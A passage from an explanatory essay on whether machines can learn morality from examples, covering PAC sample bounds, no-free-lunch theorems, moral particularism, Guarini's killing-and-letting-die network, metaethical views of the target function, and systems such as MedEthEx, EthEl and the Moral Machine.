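These results show only that suitable networks exist. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't specify how many units a given accuracy requires or guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights. In most approximation results, mathematicians choose the weights by hand. *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks* (2024) proves error bounds for networks trained by gradient descent, but *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) describes work on such guarantees as preliminary and mostly limited to shallow networks and simple functions. Training often works well in practice, so the lack of broader guarantees may reflect what mathematicians can currently prove more than what trained networks can do.

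The theorem is also less relevant to morality than it may seem. It applies equally to a wise nurse's verdicts and a careless one's. A strict rule such as "call the doctor after twelve hours" is not continuous, so a continuous network must be badly wrong somewhere near the twelve-hour mark, though perhaps over so short an interval that its average error barely changes. With 20 yes/no features, the theorem is unnecessary, because a table with 1,048,576 entries can represent any possible rule exactly. The difficulty is knowing which verdict to put in each entry.

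### How many examples are enough

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a way to say when a learner can be trusted on new cases, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Approximately correct" means that the true error is at most ε. "Probably" means that this happens with a probability of at least 1 − δ, since the examples might by bad luck be unrepresentative. Suppose H is finite and contains the target, the labels are correct, and the examples are independent random draws from the same mix of cases that the learner will meet later. If the learner picks any function in H that fits all the examples, then the following number of examples is enough:

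n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

|H| is the number of functions in H, and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is short. A function with a true error above ε gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and gets all n right with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εn). If n is as large as the formula requires, this is no more than δ.

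Suppose the designers want the assistant to be wrong on at most 5% of refusals, with 95% confidence, so ε and δ are both 0.05. If the right rule is a conjunction, each of the 20 features is either required, forbidden or ignored. That makes 3^20 candidates, about 3.5 billion, and the formula gives 499.4, so 500 examples are enough. A rule that is wrong on 5% of refusals has only about 7 chances in a trillion of getting 500 random ones right. Even if all 3.5 billion candidates were that inaccurate, the chance that at least one would get all 500 right is below 3%.

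The answer changes greatly when the designers assume less:

| What the designers assume about the right rule | Number of candidates | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| It is a conjunction | 3^20 | 500 |
| It is satisfied when either of two conjunctions is | at most 9^20 | about 940 |
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |

The last figure is nearly 14 times the number of possible refusals, partly because the formula overestimates how many examples are needed. If all descriptions were equally likely, about 3.1 million random draws would already include roughly 95% of them, and the assistant could memorise the nurse's verdicts. But it could do no more than look up her answers, and she would have to judge almost every possible refusal herself.

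If the rule can be "either of two conjunctions", the assistant could tell the doctor if a dangerous drug is involved and the patient has not asked for privacy, or if the patient seems confused. Learning such a rule needs few extra examples but may need much more computation. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* cites a proof that finding a rule of this form that fits the examples is as hard as certain problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. A learner can sometimes avoid this difficulty by searching a larger class of rules that is easier to search.

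The formula uses the number of candidates in H, so it can't be applied when H is infinite. Theorists instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the functions in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four in every possible way, so their VC dimension is 3. For rules on 20 features, the VC dimension is 20 if the rules must be conjunctions and 1,048,576 if they are unrestricted. A class is learnable in Valiant's sense, whatever the mix of cases, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

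The designers may also be wrong that H contains the right rule. They can then only aim for a function nearly as good as the best one in H, and they need more examples. A standard bound for this case is (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ), or about 20,500 examples for conjunctions. The assistant's error rate would then probably be within five percentage points of the best conjunction's, but even the best conjunction might often be wrong.

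### No free lunch

The big difference between 500 and 14.5 million comes entirely from an assumption. The "no free lunch" theorems show that some such assumption is unavoidable, and Stenseke explains them with an example about the weather. A learner has to predict whether each of three days will be sunny (S) or rainy (R). There are eight possible histories. Compare a forecaster who always predicts sun with one who predicts sun for the first day and then the same weather as the day before:

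| Weather | Mistakes by "always sunny" | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| SSS | 0 | 0 |
| SSR | 1 | 1 |
| SRS | 1 | 2 |
| SRR | 2 | 1 |
| RSS | 1 | 2 |
| RSR | 2 | 3 |
| RRS | 2 | 2 |
| RRR | 3 | 1 |

Each forecaster makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. The same is true of every other method. If all eight histories are equally likely, every forecaster is wrong half the time on average. In real life, "same as yesterday" is a decent forecast because weather tends to persist. The forecaster has to assume this persistence, and three days of data cannot establish it.

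The same is true of refusals. If every possible rule were equally likely to be the right one, the nurse's verdicts on 500 refusals would provide no evidence about any other refusal. Of all the rules that agree with those verdicts, exactly half require telling the doctor in the new case and half do not. Assuming that the right rule is a conjunction makes learning possible. An assumption that a learner uses to go beyond the examples it has seen is called an inductive bias.

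When the target is moral, an assumption like this has moral content. A conjunction cannot represent two separate grounds for telling the doctor, or a rule in which confusion counts in favour of telling in one case and against it in another. The designers may learn from the nurse's labels that no conjunction fits, but not which class to try next. The list of features also matters, because if it leaves out whether the patient's hands shake, two refusals with identical descriptions may deserve different verdicts. The right verdict is then not a function of the 20 features, and no hypothesis class built on them can contain the target.

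Stenseke concludes that the main problem with moral machine learning is how to justify the moral assumptions that learning relies on, rather than the computational complexity of learning. The designers must already have a fairly clear idea of the performance measure, so they presuppose answers to the questions they want the machine to settle. Stenseke quotes Karl Popper, who wrote in 1962 that the architects of an induction machine "must decide *a priori* what constitutes its 'world'", including which things in it count as similar.

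This seems right about where the moral difficulty lies, but "not mainly" is important because Stenseke's own survey contains many results on problems that are too hard to compute. Stenseke concludes partly from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible. The further suggestion that learning systems may be unable to produce any "new" or "genuine" moral insight is less convincing. An assistant that learned a conjunction from 500 labels would give verdicts on more than a million refusals that nobody had considered, and some of those verdicts might surprise the nurse and persuade her. The training could not settle whether a surprising verdict was an insight or a mistake, so she would still have to decide.

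### Provably moral agents

In 2016 the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked whether people could use statistical machine learning to put morality into a machine and still prove that nothing morally wrong would happen. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues give a qualified yes in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-up Learning Frameworks* (2018), a paper for the conference on AI, Ethics and Society. They ask whether one can prove that a machine will learn moral actions to within a certain error. They don't require that the machine never do wrong, because people don't meet that standard either.

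In a version for an AAAI symposium the same year, Shaw and colleagues describe moral learning as approximating a function from moral contexts to actions. Their example, which they call somewhat contrived, is an epidemic. The context describes how deadly and contagious the disease is, and the actions include isolating patients and giving them an unsafe vaccine. The learner estimates a separate value for each action in that context and picks the one with the highest value.

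They then make three large assumptions. There is an unlimited supply of examples of morally optimal behaviour. The true function belongs to a known and sufficiently narrow family. And there is a learning algorithm that suits the family. Given these, the PAC formula says how many examples are enough. (Shaw and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on the number required, but it is a number that suffices, and they acknowledge that far fewer may do in practice.)

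Shaw and colleagues illustrate the need for a suitable algorithm with an artificial map. Each point on the map is a context, and its colour is the right action. They made the map by giving each context the same action as the nearest of several typical cases. Two learners, one that assumed this rule and an ordinary neural network, both fitted every sample point, but the first made fewer mistakes on the rest of the map.

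For a model with d parameters that can each take k values, |H| is k^d, so the number of examples grows in proportion to d. This is manageable for small models, but for a network with two billion 16-bit parameters, the formula gives about 440 billion examples at ε = δ = 0.05. By contrast, the utilitarian copy of An and Du's small language model did well on new dilemmas after training on 119. So a learner may succeed with far fewer examples than the formula requires to guarantee success. One explanation is that neural networks tend towards certain "naturally occurring" functions. Shaw and colleagues think this tendency is far too vague to support any guarantee about moral actions.

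Their other proof concerns groups of machines in which each machine watches what the others do and adjusts its own decision function towards theirs. If they communicate often enough, they are certain to converge. If one assistant tells the doctor four hours after a missed dose and another waits eight, and each gives the other's choice the same weight as its own, they will settle on six. The proof shows that they will agree, but not that six hours is right. Shaw and colleagues accept this because they think detailed moral rules have meaning only within the society that produced them, so fitting in with a society is close to what they mean by learning its morality. They want the machines to start from human examples for the same reason.

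They also see that full agreement may be undesirable in a society whose groups have different principles, so they let each machine trust others more when their actions look moral by its own current principles. This allows separate groups to form, but a machine with bad principles will also learn to ignore the people best placed to correct it.

Finally, they propose to extract logical statements from the trained network and check them for contradictions. Consistency is a weak test, because an assistant that never told the doctor anything would pass. They had not yet built the checker or tested convergence in a working system, and they concede that finding the right model and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. If people can supply morally optimal examples and a family of functions that contains the right one, standard mathematics shows that a machine can probably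 learn to act almost optimally, but all the moral difficulty lies in meeting those conditions.

### Rare cases, changed circumstances and wrong labels

Even when the assumptions hold, a low average error can include disastrous mistakes. Suppose one refusal in a hundred involves a drug that is deadly to miss. An assistant that is wrong about all of these and right about everything else has a true error of 1%, well within the 5% that the designers asked for. If such refusals are one in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that a random sample of 500 contains none. To make sure the assistant gets at least half of these rare refusals right, the designers would need a true error of at most 0.05%, which takes about 50,000 examples of the conjunction rule.

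*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars that learn by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, it hardly matters whether a car keeps slightly to the left or right, but such moments are so common that small differences add up in the score. A model can improve its average score by predicting these small differences better while becoming more likely to hit a rare obstacle.

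They propose replacing the single average with many separate requirements, each with its own measure of error, mix of cases and acceptable limit. Once the machine meets a requirement, doing better on it brings no further benefit, so good behaviour on quiet roads cannot make up for collisions. The assistant might have separate requirements for deadly drugs, privacy and badgering.

Designers can then test a finished machine on requirements that they did not use in training. One of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorems covers a test in which designers draw 120 requirements at random and try the machine on 35 new cases for each, or 4,200 cases in all. A machine that exceeded the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This test is useful, but its result applies only to the population of requirements from which the designers drew,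 and people have to write those. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open whether the requirements capture what people want, and how many of them a machine must train on before it can meet new ones.

A PAC guarantee also stops holding when the mix of cases changes. If the assistant that fails on deadly drugs is moved from ordinary homes to a heart clinic where those drugs make up 40% of refusals, its error rises from 1% to 40%, although neither the assistant nor the right verdicts have changed. A change of packaging would similarly raise the error of an assistant that had learned to look for blue boxes. Its rule had no error on the old mix of cases, so the original guarantee was no reason to prefer "dangerous" to "blue".

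Collecting more labels need not help if the labels are wrong. Suppose the nurse's own verdicts are wrong on 10% of refusals, perhaps because she undervalues privacy. An assistant that matches her on all but 5% could be wrong on anywhere from 5% to 15%. With more examples, it would match her more closely and its error would approach 10%, because it is approximating her verdicts rather than the moral function.

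Asking many people can help under certain conditions. Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, suppose that there is one correct rule and that each person follows an imperfect version of it. In their example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each judge three cases with three yes/no features. No single conjunction of features fits all their verdicts, although each person's own verdicts fit one. If the learner looks for the conjunction that contradicts the fewest verdicts, it finds exactly one, but if it first takes a majority vote on each case and then looks for the best fit, four conjunctions tie. A machine can therefore learn different rules from the same judgments, depending on how its designers combine them.

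Zhang and Conitzer prove that choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest verdicts will probably recover the correct rule, if people's versions are on average closer to it than to any other rule. One verdict from each person is sufficient if there are enough people. But if the difference in average closeness halves, the bound on the number of verdicts quadruples. The condition fails if most people share the same mistake. If most nurses undervalue privacy, the method will recover their shared rule and treat the verdicts of the few who value privacy properly as noise. Zhang and Conitzer say that one need not believe in a correct rule to use the method, since the correct rule may be a "useful fiction". That is reasonable for choosing a policy people can live with, but if the correct rule is a fiction, it would be strange to say that the machine had discovered what is right.

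### How the two senses are related

Learning to approximate a function is a special case of learning to improve at a task. In Mitchell's terms, the task is to give verdicts, the experience is a set of labelled examples, and the performance measure is agreement with the target function on new cases. An assistant whose true error falls from 20% to 5% as it sees more labelled examples has improved at that task.

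Improvement does not require a target of this kind. In the earlier example with 0.2 points deducted per complaint, 80 doses and 5 complaints scored 79 points, as would 87 doses and 40 complaints. An assistant could therefore reach 79 either by leaving patients in peace or by badgering them, so it does not have to approximate any single function to do well. Two strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma were similarly tied for Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model.

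If every situation has one best action, the designers can define the target as the function that picks it. Even then, an assistant can improve its score while agreeing with that function less often. For example, its score may rise a great deal if it stops making one deadly mistake and starts making three trivial ones.

Designers who choose approximation still need a performance measure to define what counts as close. The true error counts an unnecessary call to the doctor and a failure to report a deadly omission equally. Most nurses would consider the failure worse, so the designers might count it as 50 errors, or 500. The examples do not contain that number unless the labels also record how bad each mistake would be. Approximation therefore requires both a target and a measure, while improvement requires only a measure.

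Reinforcement learning researchers also use the phrase "function approximation" in a narrower technical sense, for replacing the table of Q-learning estimates with a neural network or some other formula. In the earlier worked example, the assistant expected 0.5 from reminding the patient in an hour, and its experience led to a new estimate of 1.16. With a network, 1.16 would serve as a label, and training would adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to it. The label is partly an estimate because it includes the reward the assistant expects later, so the target changes as the network learns. The function being approximated gives the total reward an action will bring, which is different from a judgement about whether the action is moral.

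## Whether morality is a function that examples can teach

### What supervenience guarantees

The error bounds and sample sizes for learning as approximation assumed that a correct function from situations to moral verdicts exists. This follows from a principle most philosophers accept, that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, which means that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. If a nurse thinks the home-care assistant should tell the doctor about one patient's refusal but not about another's, a colleague can ask her what the difference is. It may be the drugs, the patients' wishes or something that happened last week. If she answers that the cases differ only in that telling is right in one and wrong in the other, she has probably misunderstood the word "right". Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, calls this supervenience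 undisputed, though philosophers disagree about what it implies.

Suppose someone describes every situation completely in non-moral terms. Situations with the same description must have the same moral status, so each description has exactly one verdict, which is all a function requires. The verdict can be "indeterminate" if some dilemmas have no answer.

Supervenience is not much help to a learner, because the descriptions have to be complete. The assistant's 20 yes/no features leave out the patient's shaking hands, her history with the doctor and much else that might matter. Two real situations would almost never have the same complete description, so a record of past verdicts would have no entry for the next case. Supervenience also doesn't favour any function over any other, so it does not supply the inductive bias that a learner needs. If someone tossed a coin once for each description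 and recorded the result as its verdict, the verdicts would supervene perfectly on the descriptions.

The function may also be uncomputable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so in principle someone could put all programs in a numbered list. No program on the list can compute a function that gives a different answer from the first program on the first description, from the second program on the second description, and so on. Nearly all functions are uncomputable. Nobody has shown that morality is one of them, but *Do androids dream of being good people?* (Génova et al., 2023) cites a proof that harm can be undecidable. If someone adds a harmful instruction to the end of any harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original one finishes. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program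 can work that out in every case.

The proof rules out only a method that is right about every possible program, and people have no such method either. The proof does not apply if the right verdict depends on the harm an agent could reasonably foresee, rather than on all the harm that will occur. The assistant also has to judge refusals of medicine, a much narrower class than all possible programs.

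### The argument from patterns

People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that this would be impossible if the acts a moral word applies to had no pattern in common. They begin with someone who hears about a broken promise and thinks the act was wrong. The person then learns that it saved a life and thinks it was right, but later learns that many more people died as a result and thinks it was wrong again. Each new piece of descriptive information changes the verdict, apparently in an orderly way.

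Their opponents are particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, who defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature counting for an act in one case can count against it in another. Suppose the home-care patient asks the assistant not to tell her doctor about a missed dose. Her request is normally a reason not to tell. But if her son is trying to get her house and has pressured her into asking, the request is a reason to tell.

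Holism alone does not make morality unlearnable. The single-unit network in the earlier example cannot represent the reversal, because its weight for "asked for privacy" is either positive or negative. But suppose the score for telling includes

−2 × (asked for privacy) + 4 × (asked under pressure)

A free request lowers the score by 2 and a forced one raises it by 2. A unit in a hidden layer, between the input and the output, can detect whether both "asked" and "pressed" are present, so a slightly larger network can learn the reversal from examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept that reasons change direction, but they dispute the further claim that no finite set of principles could cover all the changes.

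The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the view mainly to the observation that principles often have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions too. If the son pressed his mother to ask because he knew that the doctor was gossiping about her, her request might count against telling after all. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that virtue cannot be codified. A virtuous person sees what a situation requires, and however carefully someone turned that sensitivity into rules, following them mechanically would sometimes be wrong. McDowell relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. A pupil who has seen 2, 4, 6 and writes 8 continues the series as her teachers would, but the examples fit endless other continuations. She gets it right because she shares her teachers' reactions, and McDowell thinks moral competence is similar.

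Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, argues that moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the acts they correctly apply to need not share any non-moral feature. One model is Wittgenstein's account of games, which resemble one another in overlapping ways but have no single feature in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games would still share a disjunctive pattern. If some games have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, they all have "F1 or F2 or F3". The pattern may be enormously complex, they argue, but people must have picked it up to be able to recognise new games.

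Tsu collects several objections to this. Jay Garfield argues that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, and nobody has produced a short, clear account even of games. Tsu adds that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how anyone could grasp a pattern too complex to state. This objection is now much weaker, because face-recognition networks routinely learn rules that no engineer could write out, and these networks work on new faces.

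Another objection comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that people use rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly", and withdraw the conclusion when they hear that the bird is a penguin. These are good reasons to doubt that all wrong acts share a single feature, but they don't show that wrongness has no pattern to learn. The rule "give the same verdict as in the nearest typical case" is a function, and Shaw and colleagues used it to make their artificial map of contexts and actions.

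Tsu also points out that people consistently call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although the two minerals differ in structure and chemical composition. "Jadeite or nephrite" describes both, but Tsu considers this kind of pattern trivial, since nobody who believes in moral principles would be satisfied with "stealing or killing". That is fair if the aim is to find principles. But a learner needs few extra examples for a short disjunction, such as the earlier rule with two separate grounds for telling the doctor. A disjunction becomes hard to learn when it is nearly as long as the list of cases.

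The "no free lunch" theorems support part of the pattern argument. If people reliably extend "wrong" to new cases as other competent speakers do, their inductive bias must suit the function they are learning. But the bias may suit the function because both come from the same community. On McDowell's view, people group acts together because they share interests and feelings, and someone without these might be unable to extend the group to new cases. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who dances in colourful clothes before his elderly parents. People in China may see this as filial piety, while a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they count as pious.

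This leaves room for a machine to learn, provided it can acquire something like the community's bias. It also means that the success of language models is weak evidence against McDowell, because people have already done much of the moral grouping in the training text by using words like "betray", "badger" and "cruel". A fairer test would give the machine only physical descriptions of what happened. If a network passed, both sides could still claim to be right, because its billions of weights would be a finite rule for the verdicts but hardly a principle that anyone could follow.

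### A network trained on killing and letting die

Dancy answered the pattern argument by pointing to neural networks, which might learn the difference between right and wrong from cases without using moral principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this idea, and *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes his first experiment, published in 2006. He trained a network on 22 simple cases, labelling "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" as "permissible" and "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" as "not permissible". Most cases also appeared with the names swapped.

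Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a later version. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives, including revenge and self-defence, and eight possible consequences. The network receives each case's description one phrase at a time. Its 24 hidden units combine each new phrase with a copy of their previous values, which acts as a working memory. The desired output is 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones.

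Guarini trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. If a case could include any combination of motives and consequences, there would be 2 × 2 × 2^6 × 2^8 = 65,536 possible cases, so the network trained on fewer than one in a thousand. All of the training cases included a motive or a consequence, while some of the test cases had neither. After training, a single line through the hidden units' values separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. The network had generalised to new combinations of familiar phrases, but it could not judge a lie or a broken promise because it had no inputs for them.

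Guarini found that the network learned much faster if it had to classify the case as the phrases arrived, instead of only at the end, and some versions could not learn at all if they classified only at the end. Classifying as the phrases arrived meant that the network could change its verdict, as in the example of the broken promise. It might classify "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible until the phrase "in self-defence" arrived. This training method somewhat weakens the claim that the network learned without principles, because a teacher who labels a killing impermissible before giving any further details comes close to stating that killing is wrong unless something else justifies it.

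Guarini distinguishes between principles that are total standards and those that are contributory standards. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, every killing is wrong. If it is a contributory standard, killing counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Nobody gave the network either kind of principle, but Guarini argues that contributory standards usefully describe what it learned.

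One of the network's cases comes from a dispute about abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die if they disconnect themselves. She thinks it permissible to disconnect, and compares the case with abortion after rape. Guarini labelled allowing someone to die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The network classified a killing of this kind as impermissible. But when Guarini compared the hidden units' values across cases, this killing was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. The killing had decided the verdict, but the freedom from a burden and from an invasion of privacy still affected where the case lay. Guarini suggests that something similar might happen in people who think abortion wrong but are surprised by the force of Thomson's comparison.

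Dancy rejects contributory standards as well as total ones, so he would not welcome this reading of the network. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini doubts that neural networks support Dancy's kind of particularism. But Guarini labelled the cases himself, and with only two people and 14 motives and consequences, he could easily make each feature always count the same way, either for or against an action. Had he labelled cases so that revenge sometimes counted in favour of killing, the network would have needed a different internal structure. So the experiment supports Dancy on the limited point that a learner can generalise without being given principles, but it can't settle whether morality has principles.

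### What the labels record

If Guarini had swapped all the labels, the network would have learned just as easily to classify killing for money as permissible and killing in self-defence as impermissible. Moral labels usually record somebody's judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, say that they trained Delphi on descriptive ethical judgements, meaning judgements that people actually make.

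Many other learners depend on human labels, but someone can usually check those labels. If doctors disagree about whether a scan shows cancer, a biopsy may settle it. Thilo Hagendorff and David Danks point out that no comparable test exists for moral labels. The training data should contain only correct judgements, but to select those, developers would need a theory of what makes a judgement correct, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Developers who filter out prejudiced answers or choose careful people to write the labels are therefore relying on their own moral views. Hagendorff and Danks think developers should admit that the result partly describes people's morals and partly corrects them.

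Filtering also works only for faults that the developers notice. Hagendorff and Danks give the example of bias against animals, which they think pervades ordinary text, and which few developers try to remove. Asking more people can make the labels worse if most of them share a fault. Suppose 11 nurses independently judge a certain kind of refusal, and each judges 80% of cases correctly. Their majority verdict will be right about 99% of the time. But if each judges only 40% correctly, because they learned in training to undervalue privacy, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time.

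Accepted standards also change. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he asked at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. A machine that learned from the doctors of 1961 would have learned to conceal the diagnosis. Hagendorff and Danks worry that trained systems preserve the norms from when they were trained. Developers can retrain a system, but only after people's views have changed.

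Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a machine that learns its moral beliefs purely from data has true ones only by luck, because with bad data it would have believed the opposite just as readily. Olson compares this with lucky true belief in people, which many philosophers do not count as knowledge. He thinks machines should learn conventions from people, because only convention makes it right to wear a suit to a meeting, for example. But he thinks they should also have a few moral first principles, such as the worth of a human being, that no amount of data can overturn.

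Olson proposes a test based on experiments in which psychologists ask children whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Developers train a system on correct labels, then on a second set that reverses the labels and adds spurious exceptions, such as permission to harm people in coffee shops. The system passes if it gives up its conventions but continues to condemn harm. A purely data-driven system should fail, since it will follow the second set on both conventions and harm.

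This is a sensible test of whether strangers can corrupt a machine, but a less convincing test of moral knowledge, because somebody has to decide beforehand which norms are moral and which are conventional. The doctors of 1961 might well have regarded protecting patients from bad news as a first principle, and a machine that held on to it would have passed. Olson accepts a similar objection, that first principles written in by engineers depend on somebody's say-so as much as labels do. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on a particular society. That is plausible for the worth of a human being, but the doctors who hid the diagnosis would have accepted that principle too.

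Génova and colleagues object to the idea of learning ethics by imitation. A machine can learn chess from the moves of grandmasters without knowing what counts as winning, but somebody has to know who the grandmasters are. Somebody must likewise decide whose answers to use from surveys such as the Moral Machine, which asked people whom a driverless car should hit. If the researchers exclude sadists, they have made a moral judgement before collecting any data, and if they correct the answers for prejudice, they admit that the majority can be wrong. Génova and colleagues add that parents would be outraged if schools taught children to imitate the majority, because ethics starts with critical thinking.

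The objection is correct that the number of people who do something doesn't make it right, but the designers of a learning system need not assume that it does. They can treat people's verdicts as evidence about what is right, as a doctor treats a colleague's opinion of a scan, and choose whose verdicts to use accordingly. A learned function can also disagree with some of its labels. If a nurse who supplies the labels is occasionally careless, the simple rule that best fits her verdicts will disagree with the careless ones, and it may be more accurate than she is. The objection does refute any claim that agreement with the survey itself proves success.

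### What the target could be

Whether the machine of 1961 learned the wrong function depends on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If doctors owe patients the truth, the doctors of 1961 were mistaken, and a machine that agreed with them perfectly would be mistaken too. Labels are then only evidence of which moral claims are true. This view fits how people usually talk about moral mistakes, but it means that even unanimous labels may be wrong, and realists do not agree on another way to find out what is right.

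Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, such as being informed, impartial and seeking rules they could all live with. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) applies a similar idea to medicine without needing to settle the metaethics. Since the public is sometimes misinformed, confused or biased, researchers can ask what people would say if they were not. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall suggested this approach in his opinions on the death penalty. The doctors of 1961 might have answered differently if they had known how many patients wanted to be told. If so, their actual verdicts came from the wrong function, even though the right one also depends on human judgement.

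A learner could compare the verdicts of people who know a relevant fact with those of people who do not, and estimate how learning it would change the second group's minds. But nobody has verdicts from perfectly informed and impartial people, so the learner has to extrapolate beyond all its examples. Its designers must also decide which influences count as distortions. Fear of death, for example, might distort a patient's judgement about a risky operation, or it might be something she ought to take into account.

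Relativism makes the target function easiest to learn. If moral truth is relative to a society's standards, a machine that accurately learned the medical ethics of 1961 had learned the truth for that society, and it became wrong only when the standards changed. Shaw and colleagues took a similar view of detailed moral rules. But each society then has its own target function, and designers have to choose one, which is difficult when a hospital's doctors, nurses and patients disagree. Relativism also has difficulty accounting for reformers. A doctor who argued in 1961 that patients should know their diagnosis would have been wrong by her profession's standards, and on a simple relativist view she became right only when the profession adopted her position.

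Supervenience is compatible with all these views. Two patients in identical situations would deserve the same treatment whether the standard was independent of everyone, hypothetical or local, provided the relativist counts the society's standards as part of the situation. So a designer who knows that a function exists still does not know which one to approximate. She cannot learn this from the labels either, because a realist could treat the same verdicts as evidence, a constructivist as a starting point to revise, and a relativist as the answer.

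### Fallible teachers

Human learners also begin with other people's moral judgments. Children hear from their parents what is cruel or unfair long before they can judge for themselves, and a child in a slave-owning family might hear that slavery was natural. If a machine could not learn morality because it depended on being given good examples by luck, it would be hard to explain how people learn it.

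Olson could reply that people do more than absorb verdicts. They notice that two of their judgements conflict, hear complaints from those they have harmed, and sometimes conclude that their teachers were wrong. A machine that stops learning once it fits its labels can't do these things. This difference is real, but it concerns what happens after the first lessons, which designers can change. They could let a system look for conflicts among its verdicts, ask for information it lacks, and take input from patients as well as nurses.

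Guarini's network gives a small example of how such a correction might start. It classified the killing as impermissible, although it lay closer to the permissible cases. The network could not use this conflict, but Guarini suggests that another process could use it to reason about cases. The conflict would not show which judgement to change. Someone who finds Thomson's two cases alike can decide that abortion after rape is permissible, decide that disconnecting the violinist is wrong, or look for an overlooked difference between the cases.

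## Systems trained to predict moral verdicts

Researchers have built several systems that learn to give the same moral verdicts as people. The early ones learned from a few cases that ethicists had settled, and later ones from millions of answers from the public.

### Rules learned from ethicists

In 2006 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described MedEthEx, a program that advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user answers questions about the case instead of entering a written account of it. From the answers, the program scores each option from −2 (severe violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

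These duties often conflict, and the textbook list they come from gives no rule for which should take priority. The Andersons used inductive logic programming to learn one from examples. The program starts with the rule that every option is preferable to every other, then tightens it until it fits all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Each clause of the rule sets minimum differences between two options' scores on the duties. If a confused patient refuses an antibiotic, trying again scores +1 on avoiding harm and −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −1 and +1, so the differences are +2 and −2. Under a clause that requires at least +1 on harm and at least −2 on autonomy, the health worker should try again. If the patient fully understood the decision, accepting would score +2 on autonomy, so the difference would be −3 and the clause would no longer apply.

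Only 18 cases were possible under this scheme. The Andersons trained the program on four of them, and the rule it learned gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. The Andersons believe nobody had stated this rule before. But they took the correct answers from one book's discussion of similar cases and assumed that ethicists in general agreed with it. People had also made many of the moral judgements before the learning began, by deciding which duties mattered and how to score them.

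A second system, EthEl, used the same rule to decide when to remind patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the greatest harm that missing a dose could do, the greatest benefit that could be lost, and how many hours each would take. As the hours pass, the scores change, until the rule favours a reminder or, if the patient ignores it, a call to the doctor. This is almost exactly the home-care assistant's problem. But the rule came from cases about trying again, and the Andersons applied it to calling the doctor because the same three duties are involved. One could object that calling the doctor, unlike trying again, also discloses something about the patient.

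The Andersons later built a general version, GenEth. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) describes it as a way to codify ethical principles in any domain with ethicists' help. To test it, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions each. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88%.

### Votes on driverless cars

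The Moral Machine experiment gathered moral judgements from the public through a website built by researchers at MIT. Visitors saw a driverless car that could not stop in time and chose which of two groups it should spare. Sivill reports that by October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than three million people.

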